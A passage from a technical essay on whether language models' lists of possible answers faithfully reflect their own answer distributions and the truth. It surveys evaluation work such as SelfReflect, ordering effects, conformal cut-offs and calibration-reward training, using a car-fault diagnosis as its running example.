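In another part of the survey experiment, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options and the phrasing of the question from one simulated person to the next. This reduced the average distance to the real results from 0.46 to 0.36. For a model called Qwen3-8B, it also reduced the distance to the percentages the model stated when asked directly, from 0.51 to 0.29. The answers had been narrow partly because the question was always asked the same way, and a firm belief about a car shouldn't depend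 on how the question is asked.

The objection holds for chatbots that have been through instruction training, but it is weaker for models fresh from initial training. Those models are usually well calibrated, so if an answer made up 60% of such a model's sample, a car owner could use that share exactly as they would use a well-informed person's 60% belief, whether or not it counts as a belief. The owner needs the shares to match how often each fault is the actual cause, which can be checked against repair records without a theory of machine belief.

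By that standard, the owner should want an option list to reflect the probabilities the model states when asked about the car, provided that someone has checked them against actual faults. Those probabilities address the owner's question directly, whereas repeated answers mostly show which answer the model favours, and scores for separate sentences depend partly on phrasing. The poor results on self-prediction matter less than they might seem to, since the owner wants to know about the car, not the model's next reply. Repeated answers are still useful as a warning, because the owner has reason to doubt any one of them if they disagree, but their agreement is only weak reassurance.

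This choice affects which replies count as faithful. Both the faithfulness formula and SelfReflect, a test of whether a model's summary matches its sampled answers, compare a reply with what the model tends to answer. For the model in the first table of this section, an owner who read "It's the battery" as a certainty would hold beliefs at a total variation distance of only 0.03 from the model's repeated answers. A reply that led the owner to the model's stated probabilities of 55%, 25% and 20% would leave a distance of 0.42. Yet if about half of such cars have a flat battery, the second reply would serve the owner much better.

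## Whether models' option lists match their answer distributions

A reply that lists several answers looks like a report of what else the model might have said. Researchers can check this by asking the model the same question many times and comparing its answers with the list. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) did this for 20 models in *SelfReflect*. The paper is the latest version of *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, which gave the example of Paris, Toulouse and Marseille.

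### What an ideal summary conveys

Suppose someone is using either the lopsided model (92%, 5%, 3%) or the balanced one (36%, 34%, 30%) and considers the two equally likely. They should give "the battery" a 64% probability of being the next answer. Seeing fifty of the model's answers would show which model it is and cut the average entropy of the next answer from 0.90 to 0.71. Seeing only the list of three causes would leave the entropy at 0.90, because either model could have written that list.

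This reduction in entropy, 0.19 for the 50 answers and zero for the list, is called mutual information. Kirchhof and colleagues define an ideal summary as one that carries the same information about the next answer as the sampled answers do:

I(samples; next answer) = I(summary; next answer)

They prove that this is equivalent to a more practical requirement, that someone who has read only the summary should predict the next answer exactly as they would after reading all the samples. An ideal summary therefore can't leave out a possibility, add one or misstate how likely each is. In the car example, "almost certainly the battery" would supply the missing information, provided only the lopsided model would write it.

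### The hidden-word test

Predicting a whole answer is difficult because the same answer can have many wordings. The SelfReflect test instead requires predicting one word at a time.

1. The tester asks the model the question 50 times and keeps the answers.
2. The tester asks once more and hides one word of the fresh answer, such as the surname in "The first Australian Prime Minister Edmund _ was elected in 1901."
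3. A second model, the judge, reads the summary and gives a probability for each word that could fill the gap.
4. The judge does the same after reading the 50 answers instead of the summary.
5. The tester measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities.

The score is the average distance across all hidden words except common ones such as "the". The average covers 50 fresh answers to each of 3,000 questions, 1,000 from each of three collections. The judge is Qwen2.5 7B, a fairly small model.

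The last step uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by how far it moves. SelfReflect treats all words as equally far apart, so only the amount matters, and the result equals the total variation distance used earlier for the car. In the Australian example, the judge gives "Barton" 70% and "Deakin" 28% after reading the summary, and 78% and 18% after reading the samples. About a tenth of the probability has to move, so the distance is about 0.10.

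Before measuring the distance, Kirchhof and colleagues flatten the judge's probabilities with a temperature of 5. Otherwise the judge would put nearly all its probability on one word and almost none on synonyms. Flattening also makes the scores smaller. If a list implied equal shares for the three car parts while the samples implied 92%, 5% and 3%, the distance, counting only those three words, would be 0.59 before flattening and 0.15 afterwards. The scores below are the distances multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

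The paper illustrates the score with an example in which a model was asked who received the first Nobel Prize in physics. The model named Wilhelm Röntgen in four of seven answers, Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman in two, and Henri Becquerel in one.

| Summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Röntgen only | 102 |
| Most likely Röntgen, but could be Lorentz and Zeeman or Becquerel | 84 |
| The same, adding that Röntgen discovered X-rays | 78 |
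| Most likely Becquerel, but could be Lorentz and Zeeman or Röntgen | 92 |

Leaving out the alternatives lowers the score by 18 points, and naming the wrong favourite lowers it by 8. But leaving out the X-rays lowers it by 6, even though this doesn't affect what readers learn about who might have won. The score therefore reflects both how well a reply conveys doubt and how much incidental detail it repeats, and a small difference between two methods could come from either.

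### How well the score works

To test the score, Kirchhof and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, write better and worse summaries of the same samples, then checked which scored better. They also tried the more common method of having a language model rate each summary from 0 to 10.

| Better summary | Worse summary | SelfReflect agrees | Model's rating agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most likely A, but could also be B" | "A" | 85% | 19% |
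| "Most likely A, but could also be B" | "Either A or B" | 73% | 35% |
| The same, with percentages | "Either A or B" | 80% | 35% |

The ratings may look worse than chance partly because scores out of 10 often tie. Even so, they are a poor way to tell faithful lists from unfaithful ones, which is a problem for studies that rely on them.

The 85% is an average over three collections of questions. SelfReflect was correct 95% of the time on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, but only 68% and 69% of the time on the other two. Its results against the bare "or" list varied less, from 68% to 74%. When people wrote the summaries, it rated "most likely A" above the bare list in 93% of pairs, but there were only 29 pairs.

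The bare lists gave the options in order of frequency. If the judge read that order as a ranking, it could have recovered much of the information in "most likely", which would make the two kinds of summary harder to distinguish. We can't tell from the test whether the judge did this. A small language model may also interpret "A or B" differently than a person would.

Kirchhof and colleagues asked people to compare summaries, but not to interpret them. Each rater saw a trivia question, ten answers from the model Phi-4 and two summaries, and chose the summary that fitted the answers better. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, SelfReflect's agreement with the majority of five raters was 0.69, and the raters' agreement with one another was 0.72. This comparison slightly favours SelfReflect, because a majority is less erratic than a single person and so easier to agree with.

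Raters agreed much less, at 0.44, when one summary was good and the other was just the model's single best answer. The two may often have been about equally good. In the main experiment, Phi-4 gave the same answer every time to 69% of the trivia questions, and for those a single answer is the best summary.

### Asking for possibilities, or sampling them

The main experiment compared four kinds of reply. In the first, the model gave its single best answer. In the second, the researchers prompted the model to list all the main possibilities and mark the likelier ones with words such as "most likely" and "could also be". In the third, the model also reasoned about the possibilities before summarising them. In the fourth, the model summarised ten separate answers that the researchers had drawn from it.

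| Model | Single answer | All possibilities | With reasoning first | Summary of ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Phi-4 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 89 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 96 | 101 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 97 |

Models usually scored worse when asked for possibilities than when giving one answer, and usually worse still when they reasoned first. Reasoning improved the scores of Ministral 8B and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, but only by two points each. Models built to reason before answering did no better. Qwen3 32B, for example, scored 93 with a single answer and 96 with a reasoned summary.

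Summarising ten samples beat the single answer for every model except two of the smallest. The gains were three to seven points, and there may not be much room for more. When people summarised answers from Qwen2.5 72B by hand, their summaries scored 90, and the model's own summaries of its samples scored 88 on the same questions. So models can describe a spread of answers well enough when given the samples, but they failed to produce a list that matched the spread without seeing them.

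Generating ten samples and a summary took 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 for a single answer. Extra samples soon stop helping. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5 72B's score (lower is better) improved from 84 with ten samples to 82 with fifty, and didn't improve further with a hundred.

The samples agreed for about half of those questions, so the summary looked like an ordinary answer. In most other cases the summary named two or three options. In about 5% the answers varied widely, and the model listed them. When asked for the highest award in the Boys' Brigade, a British youth organisation, it gave 11 answers. Kirchhof and colleagues suggest that describing the range might be better in such cases, for instance by saying that the answer is a large British technology firm but the model isn't sure which.

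They also tried to teach the skill to a model, Qwen3 8B, by training it on 10,000 summaries of samples. After 20 passes through the Natural Questions examples, its score on those questions had improved from 93 to 87 (lower is better). On new questions from the same collection, its score barely changed, from 94 to 93, and on trivia questions it got worse, from 95 to 98. The model had apparently memorised which options belonged to which question.

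### What the length of a list reveals

To find out why reasoned summaries did so badly, Kirchhof and colleagues sorted 1,500 of Qwen2.5 72B's summaries by whether they gave one answer or several. They sorted the samples for the same questions likewise, counting them as agreeing if at most one or two differed from the rest. The table gives shares of all the questions.

| | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several |
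|---|---|---|
| Samples agree | 18% | 36% |
| Samples differ | 7% | 39% |

In 36% of the questions, the model offered alternatives that it hardly ever gave when asked directly. These were two-thirds of the questions on which its samples agreed. Always giving a single answer would avoid this, but it would omit real alternatives in the 46% of questions on which the samples differed.

A user can also use the same figures to estimate, from a reply, whether the model's answers vary across samples. Before the user reads the reply, the chance that they vary is 46%. A list of several options raises it only to 52%, so the list is almost no evidence that the model would answer differently another time. A single answer is stronger evidence, raising the chance that the samples agree from 54% to 72%.

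Even that may overstate what a user learns about a particular question. On SimpleQA, the hardest collection, the model gave several options about nine times in ten whether or not its samples agreed. Some of the overall pattern arises because the model gives several options more often on hard collections, where its samples also vary more. That part of the pattern doesn't help a user tell which questions within a collection the model answers inconsistently.

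The extra options help a little if a reader only needs the correct answer to be somewhere on the list. On Natural Questions, the correct answer appeared in 71% of single answers, 74% of reasoned summaries and 76% of summaries of samples. The reasoned summaries were about two and a half times as long as single answers, and the summaries of samples were shorter than the reasoned ones.

The newest models tested, Qwen3 and Llama 4, came out in April 2025, and no published test appears to have repeated the experiment with the leading models of late 2026. Larger models did no better than small ones at listing their own alternatives, which gives some reason to doubt that size alone has fixed the problem. Later training may have fixed it.

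### Lists of airports

A more recent experiment shows how much our assessment of a list depends on what we compare it with. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked Llama 3.3 70B where a traveller from Indianapolis would fly, given 300 American airports to choose from. When they asked for one destination 300 times at temperature 1, the model named Chicago's O'Hare airport 97% of the time and Midway, also in Chicago, the other 3%. When they asked for probabilities instead, it spread them over 34 airports, with the top five totalling only 46%.

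Suppose the model gave the traveller its five favourite airports. At least three of them would be padding judging by its repeated answers, but judging by its stated probabilities, the list would leave out more than half of what it considers possible. The question is about preferences, so it has no correct answer that could show which comparison is right.

Other 2026 work that compares models with people's real answers agrees with the earlier survey results for GPT-4o. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models match the spread of people's answers more closely when they state a distribution than when researchers sample them repeatedly. Models trained specifically on human behaviour tend to match it more closely when sampled. Centaur-70B, for example, ranked second when sampled and last when stating a distribution. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes the same trade-off in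 opinion surveys and looks for a single distribution that balances the two.

A single model's favourites on such lists are fairly stable. Huang and colleagues compared 74 pairs of distributions that a model had stated at a low temperature in reply to the same request. The top five airports were identical in 36 of the pairs, and most of the variation was further down the lists. But favourites often differed between models. Two large versions of Llama, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, had the same favourite for only 30% of the traveller profiles. A user who gets the same options from one chatbot every time therefore can't assume that another chatbot would name them.

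### Whether the likeliest comes first

The scores say little about order, because the prompts told the models to mark their favourite in words.

The most direct evidence comes from Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*. They had Llama 3.3 write up to 20 wrong but plausible answers to each of 8,000 questions, with a plausibility score from 0 to 100 for each answer. The order of the answers had no significant correlation with these scores. More famous answers, as measured by visitors to their Wikipedia pages, tended to come earlier, much as people name first whatever comes to mind most easily.

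One question asked who is regarded as the father of modern behaviourism, the school of psychology that studies observable behaviour. The right answer is John B. Watson. Sigmund Freud came first on the list of wrong answers, with a plausibility of 10, while B. F. Skinner, the most plausible at 80, came twelfth.

Since the prompt excluded the correct answer, the study can't show whether models put their overall favourite first. The prompt also didn't ask for a ranking, and a list of 20 may be less ordered than a list of three. If models put their favourite first and name the rest in no particular order, a reader can still learn a good deal from the list. The earlier calculation gave averages of 61%, 28% and 11% for three fully ranked options. If only the first place is reliable, the averages become 61%, 19% and 19%.

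Habits of phrasing also affect order. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, studied fixed pairs such as "men and women". They took 75 pairs in eight languages and counted how often each order occurs in large collections of text. Then they calculated the probability that six small open-weight models gave to each order:

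share of "A and B" = p("A and B") / [p("A and B") + p("B and A")]

The models usually favoured the conventional order, especially when the convention was strong, but they matched its strength less well. In Indonesian and Turkish, for example, they often preferred the conventional order too strongly or too weakly. Yang and colleagues could also shift one model's preference by adding a fixed signal to its internal activity. The pairs weren't answers to a question, so the study shows that models have ordering habits but not how often those habits override likelihood in a list of options.

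The order in which a model lists options may not match the probabilities it gives them. A model that considers flu more likely could still write "a cold or the flu" because people usually say it that way. Suppose a model orders the two by likelihood half the time and by habit the other half, and habit puts the cold first nine times in ten. A reader with no other information who sees "a cold or the flu" should be 68% sure that the model considers the cold more likely. A reader who sees "the flu or a cold" should be 92% sure that it considers flu more likely. The unusual order is stronger evidence because habit seldom produces it.

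The order in which a user lists options can also affect the model's choice. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), whose tests included Gemini 3.0 Pro, found that models asked to pick at random from "left, right, up, down, fire" seemed to prefer "up". When the prompt listed "up, down, left, right, fire", they tended to pick "left" and "right". Choosing at random is quite unlike diagnosing a fault, but the result suggests caution about reading much into a model's answer to "Is it the battery, the starter motor or the fuel pump?"

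### Four ways for a list to go wrong

A list can misrepresent a model's answers in four ways, which involve either the options it includes or how it presents them.

- **Padding** adds options that the model hardly ever gives. Asked when the artist Tatsuo Miyajima had his first solo exhibition, Qwen2.5 72B answered 1988 in all ten of the samples that Kirchhof and colleagues print. Its reasoned summary added that it could have been as early as 1986.
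- **Omission** leaves out options that the model does give. Asked which main road passes through both Preston and Harrogate in northern England, the same model named the A65 seven times and the A59 three times. Its summary mentioned the A65 and the A683 but not the A59, which is the correct answer.
- **Wrong order** puts a less likely option ahead of a likelier one, as when Freud came before Skinner.
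- **Flattening** presents unequal options as if they were equal. The seven Nobel answers would suffer this if the model summed them up as "Röntgen, Lorentz and Zeeman, or Becquerel".

How much each failure misleads a reader depends on how the reader interprets the list. The table applies all four failures to the Nobel question, which the model answers with Röntgen 57% of the time, Lorentz and Zeeman 29%, and Becquerel 14%. It compares two readers, one who gives every option an equal share and one who treats the order as a ranking and assigns the average shares calculated earlier. Each figure is the total variation distance between the reader's estimate and the model's answer distribution.

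| Reply | Failure | Equal shares | Order as ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röntgen, Lorentz and Zeeman, or Becquerel | Flattening | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Röntgen, Lorentz and Zeeman, Becquerel, Curie or Planck | Padding | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Becquerel, Lorentz and Zeeman, or Röntgen | Wrong order | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Röntgen | Omission | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Padding most misleads readers who ignore order, because they give every listed name the same probability, so each extra name lowers the probability they give the real candidates. Flattening barely affects readers who trust the order, and padding has little effect on them as long as the unlikely names come last, but a reversed list misleads them more than anything else in the table. Omission affects both kinds of reader equally, since neither can assign a probability to a name they haven't seen.

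Kirchhof and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how often padding and omission occur, at least in the models they tested. The figures don't show how often flattening occurs, because the researchers instructed the models to say which options were more likely. Users seldom include that instruction when they ask a chatbot something like why their car won't start.

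## Methods for making option lists informative

Developers, not just users, can ask a chatbot to say which options are more likely, by putting the request in the instructions it receives before every conversation. They can also use a statistical procedure to decide which options to show, or train the model to report its uncertainty. These methods differ in how much they change the model and in what the list should match, such as the model's own answers or the truth.

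### Asking for probabilities

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a prompt that asks for five possible responses and a probability for each. They compare it with asking for one response or for five without probabilities. They argue that a chatbot tends to give the most typical reply, but that which reply is typical depends on the request. In the car example, if the owner asks for one cause, the typical reply is the most common cause. If the owner asks for five causes, the typical reply is a list of related causes given equal weight. If the owner also asks for probabilities, the typical reply includes figures that resemble how often each cause appears in the text the model first learned from.

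They suggest that later training also narrows a model's answers because the people who rate answers prefer familiar wording. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses, raters tended to find the more predictable one more helpful. If training rewards predictability, it has the same effect among equally good answers as lowering the temperature. If that effect were as strong as halving the temperature, probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15% would become 81%, 14% and 5%.

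Asking the model for a list of pieces with probabilities made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one piece at a time. A plain list sometimes did nearly as well. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 when the model wrote them one at a time, 2.93 when it listed them and 3.01 when it added probabilities. Adding probabilities made more difference for poems, where the ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

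Zhang and colleagues also used 40 factual questions with many right answers, such as "Name a US state". The prompt produced a wider range of answers, nearly all of them correct, and their frequencies were closer to those in a large public collection of training text. This test counted how often each answer appeared and ignored the stated probabilities, which the researchers checked only for the question about states. Averaged over ten replies, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet stated for that question had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12 from the frequencies in the text. This measure is zero when two distributions match, and 0.12 is roughly the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 73% of the time.

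That match is good but of little use to a car owner, because people may write far more about puzzling faults than about flat batteries. How often a cause appears in text is therefore a poor guide to how often it stops a car from starting. Frequency in text also differs from the model's own answer distribution, since a model asked for one state at a time kept naming a few, such as California and Texas.

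One version of the prompt asks for responses that each have a probability below 10%. Five such responses total less than 50%, so responses not on the list must account for more than half the probability. This may help a novelist, but a car owner who asks why the car won't start could get a list that omits a dead battery because it is too likely.

Asking a model for probabilities doesn't reliably make its list more complete. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o could write up to 100 answers to each of a set of simple questions. Its lists covered 92.8% of the possible answers when the prompt only asked for all of them, and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. The probabilities could still help a reader, but only if they are accurate.

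Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) tested accuracy more directly in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*. Their prompt asks a model to reason about all the possible answers and give them probabilities that total 100%. When the model can't list every answer, it puts the remaining probability on "None of the above". The table shows expected calibration error on open-ended questions. To calculate it, researchers group answers by stated confidence and average the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

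| What the model gives | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer and its confidence | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Two answers and their probabilities | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| All possible answers and "None of the above" | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| All possible answers only | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The "None of the above" option mattered most for the smaller model, which would otherwise have had to divide 100% among an incomplete set of answers. When the models were less confident, they tended to list more answers and put more probability on "None of the above", so the length of the list was informative about their confidence. The probabilities are meant to match how often each answer is correct, but the calibration errors cover only each model's top answer, so they don't show whether a second option given 20% is correct 20% of the time.

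The prompt worked badly for mathematics, where a model usually follows one line of reasoning to one result. Qwen3-4B solved 73% of olympiad problems when it gave one answer and a confidence, and 67% when it had to give a distribution. Further training removed the difference.

A model can list options with probabilities in one reply, though this takes more text than a single answer. The best method in the SelfReflect experiments, drawing ten separate answers and summarising them, took more than twice as long as a single answer. The summary is based on answers the model actually gave, which a prompt alone can't guarantee.

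### Setting a cut-off from past cases

Conformal prediction, the procedure behind the lists in the image-labelling trials, selects which of a model's options to show without changing the model. Hullman and colleagues describe the common "split" version, which sets a cut-off using cases with known answers.

Suppose a garage wants lists that contain the true fault at least 80% of the time. It has found the faults in nine cars and follows these steps.

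1. For each car, it looks up the probability the model gave to the true fault. The nine figures are 92%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 36%, 15% and 4%.
2. It subtracts each figure from 1 to get a score for how badly the model did. The scores run from 0.08 to 0.96.
3. It multiplies the target by the number of cars plus one, rounding up if necessary. Here 0.8 × 10 is 8, so it takes the eighth-lowest score, 0.85.
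4. For a new car, it names every cause that scores 0.85 or less, which means every cause with a probability of at least 15%.

For a 90% target, the garage would use the ninth score, 0.96, and name every cause with a probability of at least 4%. The cut-offs for the 80% and 90% targets are the same as those in the two earlier naming rules, so the lists are also the same. For example, the lopsided model would name only the battery with the 80% target and add the starter motor with the 90% target.

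For a 95% target, the garage would need a tenth score. It has only nine, so it would have to name every possible cause.

The guarantee's only main assumption is that the new car is like the other nine, in the sense that shuffling all ten would make no difference. Its score is then equally likely to hold any rank from first to tenth, and has at least an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the model often gives the true fault a low probability, the cut-off falls and the lists get longer.

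The assumption fails if the nine cars broke down in summer and the new one in January. Nine cars is also a very small sample. The 80% is an average over all the sets of cars the garage might have used, and the cut-off from any one set could easily give a rate ten points higher or lower. With 900 cars, the rate would typically deviate by about a tenth as much.

Like the prompt from Wang and colleagues, this method aims at the truth. Its lists also follow a known naming rule, so a reader who knows the cut-off can learn something from their length. But a reader who sees only the 80% target and the names can't work out the cut-off.

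This method is harder to apply to open-ended text. The garage had a fixed list of causes to score, but a chatbot's answer could be almost any string of words. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that listing and scoring every possible answer is generally impractical, especially when the model reasons at length before each one. A developer could instead score a sample of candidate answers, but if the right answer is missing from the sample for one question in four, no cut-off can raise the success rate above 75%. The developer also needs past questions that resemble the new ones, which is hard to meet because people ask chatbots about everything from cars to Roman law.

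### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can change what the model says in the first place. The usual reward, one point for a correct answer, makes a lucky guess worth as much as a well-founded one. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence, q, after each answer, and subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. A model that assigns 90% to its answer loses 0.01 points if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

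A short calculation shows why the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on what the model states, and it is smallest when q equals p. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

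Suppose the battery really has a 55% chance of being at fault and the starter motor 25%. Naming the battery with 55% confidence earns 0.30 points on average. Naming it with 92% confidence earns 0.17, and naming the starter motor with 25% confidence earns 0.06.

Other scoring rules can make accurate confidence optimal but still encourage bad answers. With the Brier penalty alone and no point for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by blaming the cigarette lighter and stating 0% confidence. The logarithmic penalty used in text prediction has the same problem, even with the point for correctness. If the best answer has a 55% chance of being right and the model states that confidence, the average penalty is 0.69, more than the expected gain of 0.55. Naming the cigarette lighter with 0% confidence incurs no penalty, so it scores better on average whenever the best answer has less than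 about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, often with one or both missing. Ordinary training gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while training with the Brier penalty gave 62.1% accuracy and an error of 0.03. On six other question sets, the error was 0.40 before this training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after training with the penalty. The penalty improved calibration on unfamiliar questions too, but a typical error of 21 percentage points is still large.

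Some of the improvement came from having the model analyse its own uncertainty, which raised its average reply length from 113 tokens (pieces of text) to 249. Without that analysis, the calibration error was 0.09.

The method gives one answer and one confidence. To see how well it works across several answers, Damani and colleagues sampled answers to each question repeatedly, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages. The totals were close to 100% on the kind of question used in training but higher on other kinds. An app that built its lists this way could therefore show an owner causes whose probabilities total more than 100%.

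### Training a model to write the whole list

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend the reward to lists. Their method, Multi-Answer RL (reinforcement learning), has the model reason once and then give exactly K different answers. It earns a point for each correct one. In the full version it also gives each answer a confidence, and loses the average Brier penalty:

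reward = number of correct answers − (1/K) × Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

When the model gives three answers with accurate confidences, an answer with probability p of being right adds (2p + p²)/3 to the average reward. Since this rises with p, the model earns the highest average reward by giving the three answers most likely to be right. The developers give no reward if any two answers are the same.

They trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 descriptions of patients, each with a set of acceptable diagnoses, and compared the sets of three answers it produced.

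| Method | Correct answers per set | Accuracy of the first answer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one answer, sample three times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1,191 |
| Train on one answer, ask for three | 0.67 | 0.42 | 695 |
| Train on sets of three | 0.79 | 0.42 | 677 |
| Train on sets of three, with confidence | 0.77 | 0.43 | 510 |

The accuracy in the first row is for one sample chosen at random. The paper's formula would make the first column a share of the three answers, but the reported confidences and accuracies fit only if the column is a count.

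The model trained on sets of answers gave more correct diagnoses in just over half the text, but its first answer was correct less often. The new training didn't cause that drop, since the ordinary model's first-answer accuracy also fell to 42% when it was asked for three answers. A developer who wants both a list and the best single answer might therefore do better to ask for them separately.

Other tasks didn't involve the same trade-off. On hard trivia questions with missing information, the number of correct answers per set rose from 0.17 to 0.27, while first-answer accuracy stayed at 19%. On programming problems, where several programs can be right, both figures rose.

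The confidence penalty worked well for diagnosis, reducing the calibration error from 0.13 to 0.02. To measure this error, Puri and colleagues combined the three confidences into a probability that at least one answer was right, and compared it with how often at least one was. On the trivia questions, the penalty reduced the error only from 0.47 to 0.44, because the model tended to make its three confidences total 100%. The right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time, so most of the probability should have gone to answers the model hadn't named.

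Leaving that probability unassigned earns a higher reward, but only slightly. Suppose the three answers have a 19%, 4% and 4% chance of being right and the model states 40%, 30% and 30%. The misstatement lowers its reward by an average of 0.06 points, while a correct answer is worth one point. Puri and colleagues say that more exploration during training could in principle have corrected this, but it didn't.

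The "None of the above" line from Wang and colleagues is designed for this problem. It lets a model assign probability to answers it hasn't listed while its figures still total 100%. They also trained models with a Brier reward, and gave a reward of −1 to any reply whose probabilities didn't total 100%. For Qwen3-4B, the calibration error on open-ended questions fell from 0.33 to 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the same model trained to give one answer and a confidence. These errors again cover only the top answer, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable. Still, giving the remaining probability its own line seems more likely to work than relying on a model to leave some unassigned.

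### First place and fixed length

The Multi-Answer reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers. Yet Puri and colleagues found that the model treats its first answer as the most likely, even when it gives no confidence levels.

These results let us estimate how much a reader could learn from the order of the answers. Each trivia question had one right answer, which appeared somewhere in the list of three 27% of the time and in first place 19% of the time. So when the list contained the right answer, that answer came first about 70% of the time, compared with 33% if order were unrelated to correctness. Order was much less informative for the programs, where 49% of first answers and about 43% of the others were correct.

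A reader of these lists would be right to favour the first option, at least for trivia. But the reward doesn't depend on the order of the options, so further training could change the order without lowering the model's score. A developer who wants readers to rely on order could add a bonus for putting the best answer first.

In one printed example, the order is more informative than the numbers. For a patient who is coughing up blood and has a fever, the model's reasoning ranks tuberculosis first, pneumonia second and bronchitis third, and describes bronchitis as possible "but less so". The model then gives them confidences of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so a reader who looked only at the figures would think pneumonia and bronchitis equally likely. The model may have shown the same habit of making the total 100%, giving bronchitis whatever was left after the first two. Several diagnoses can be acceptable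 at once in this collection, so the confidences didn't need to add up to any particular total.

A single example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that the numbers beside a list can leave out a distinction the model made in its reasoning. Readers might do better with both the order and the numbers than with either alone.

Fixing K also means readers can't learn anything from the number of options. With K set to three, the model follows the "always name three" rule from the earlier example. Accurate confidences can replace the lost information, but the version trained without them gives readers only the options and their order.

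A larger K also lets in weaker answers. Puri and colleagues trained the version without confidences to give two, three, four or five diagnoses. The number of correct ones per set rose with K, but the share of listed diagnoses that were correct fell from 78% with two to 62% with five. (These shares are far higher than 0.79 correct answers out of three would imply, so this test must have counted correct answers differently.)

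K has to be fixed because the reward doesn't deduct points for extra answers. If a model without the confidence penalty could choose the length, it would score highest by naming everything it could think of. One solution would be to deduct a fixed amount for each option. With a deduction of 0.15 points, an option would be worth naming only if its chance of being right was above 15%, so the reward would teach the model the 15% naming rule. The length of the list would then be informative again, and developers could tell users the cut-off.

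### Making the answers match the stated probabilities

In two papers from 2026, researchers train a model to give answers at the frequencies a request calls for, rather than to describe its answers better. Prompting had helped little, even when Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 20 examples in the right proportions or told it to draw a random number and choose the option whose range contained it.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) trains models on made-up requests to draw numbers from mathematical distributions. One version calculates the right probability for each piece of text. For example, if a model writes one digit at a time and must choose evenly among the numbers from 1 to 12, the first digit should be 1 a third of the time, since 1, 10, 11 and 12 all start with it. This kind of training improved sampling in 12 models, including from types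 of distribution not used in training.

*Sample What You Say* (2026) applies a similar idea to survey answers and to drawing balls from an urn. The prompt states the probability of each option, and the model has to make one draw. Without the training, the error was 0.25 on both tasks even at the best temperature setting. With it, the errors fell to 0.04 and 0.03. The training also improved results when the prompt left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them, for instance from the respondent's country.

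In both papers, the target is a distribution that the request states or implies. If a prompt gives the battery a 55% chance, a well-trained model will say "the battery" 55% of the time, whether or not 55% is right for that car.

This would make repeated answers more informative. An owner who asked for a single cause in ten fresh conversations and got "the battery" five or six times could take that share as the model's estimate of how likely the battery is to be the cause. But an owner who asks only once wants the most likely cause, so developers would probably want this behaviour only when a user asks for a random draw or a simulated survey.

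Summarising repeated samples is still the most direct way to make a list match the model's own answer distribution, and the attempt to train Qwen3 8B to produce such lists itself mostly failed on new questions. The calibration rewards instead train a model's stated probabilities to match how often its answers are correct, which is what the car's owner needs. If a model's stated probabilities were well calibrated and it also drew its answers in those proportions, its list could match both its own answer distribution and the truth. None of these papers combines the two kinds of training.

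## What honesty asks of a list of options

Suppose the lopsided model, which gives the battery a 92% chance, replies, "It could be the battery, the starter motor or the fuel pump." The reply is true, but it may still mislead the owner.

One way to tell whether a reply misled the owner is to compare what they believed before and after reading it. Suppose they thought there was a 45% chance that the battery was the cause. If they divide the probability equally among the three causes listed, they lower that to 33%, which is further from the model's figure. If the model is right about the car, they would have done better not to ask. An owner who takes the order as a ranking moves to about 61%, which is closer to the model's figure, so the same true sentence helps them.

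This test ignores what the speaker meant to do. Philosophers who write about misleading usually care about that a great deal.

### Lying and misleading

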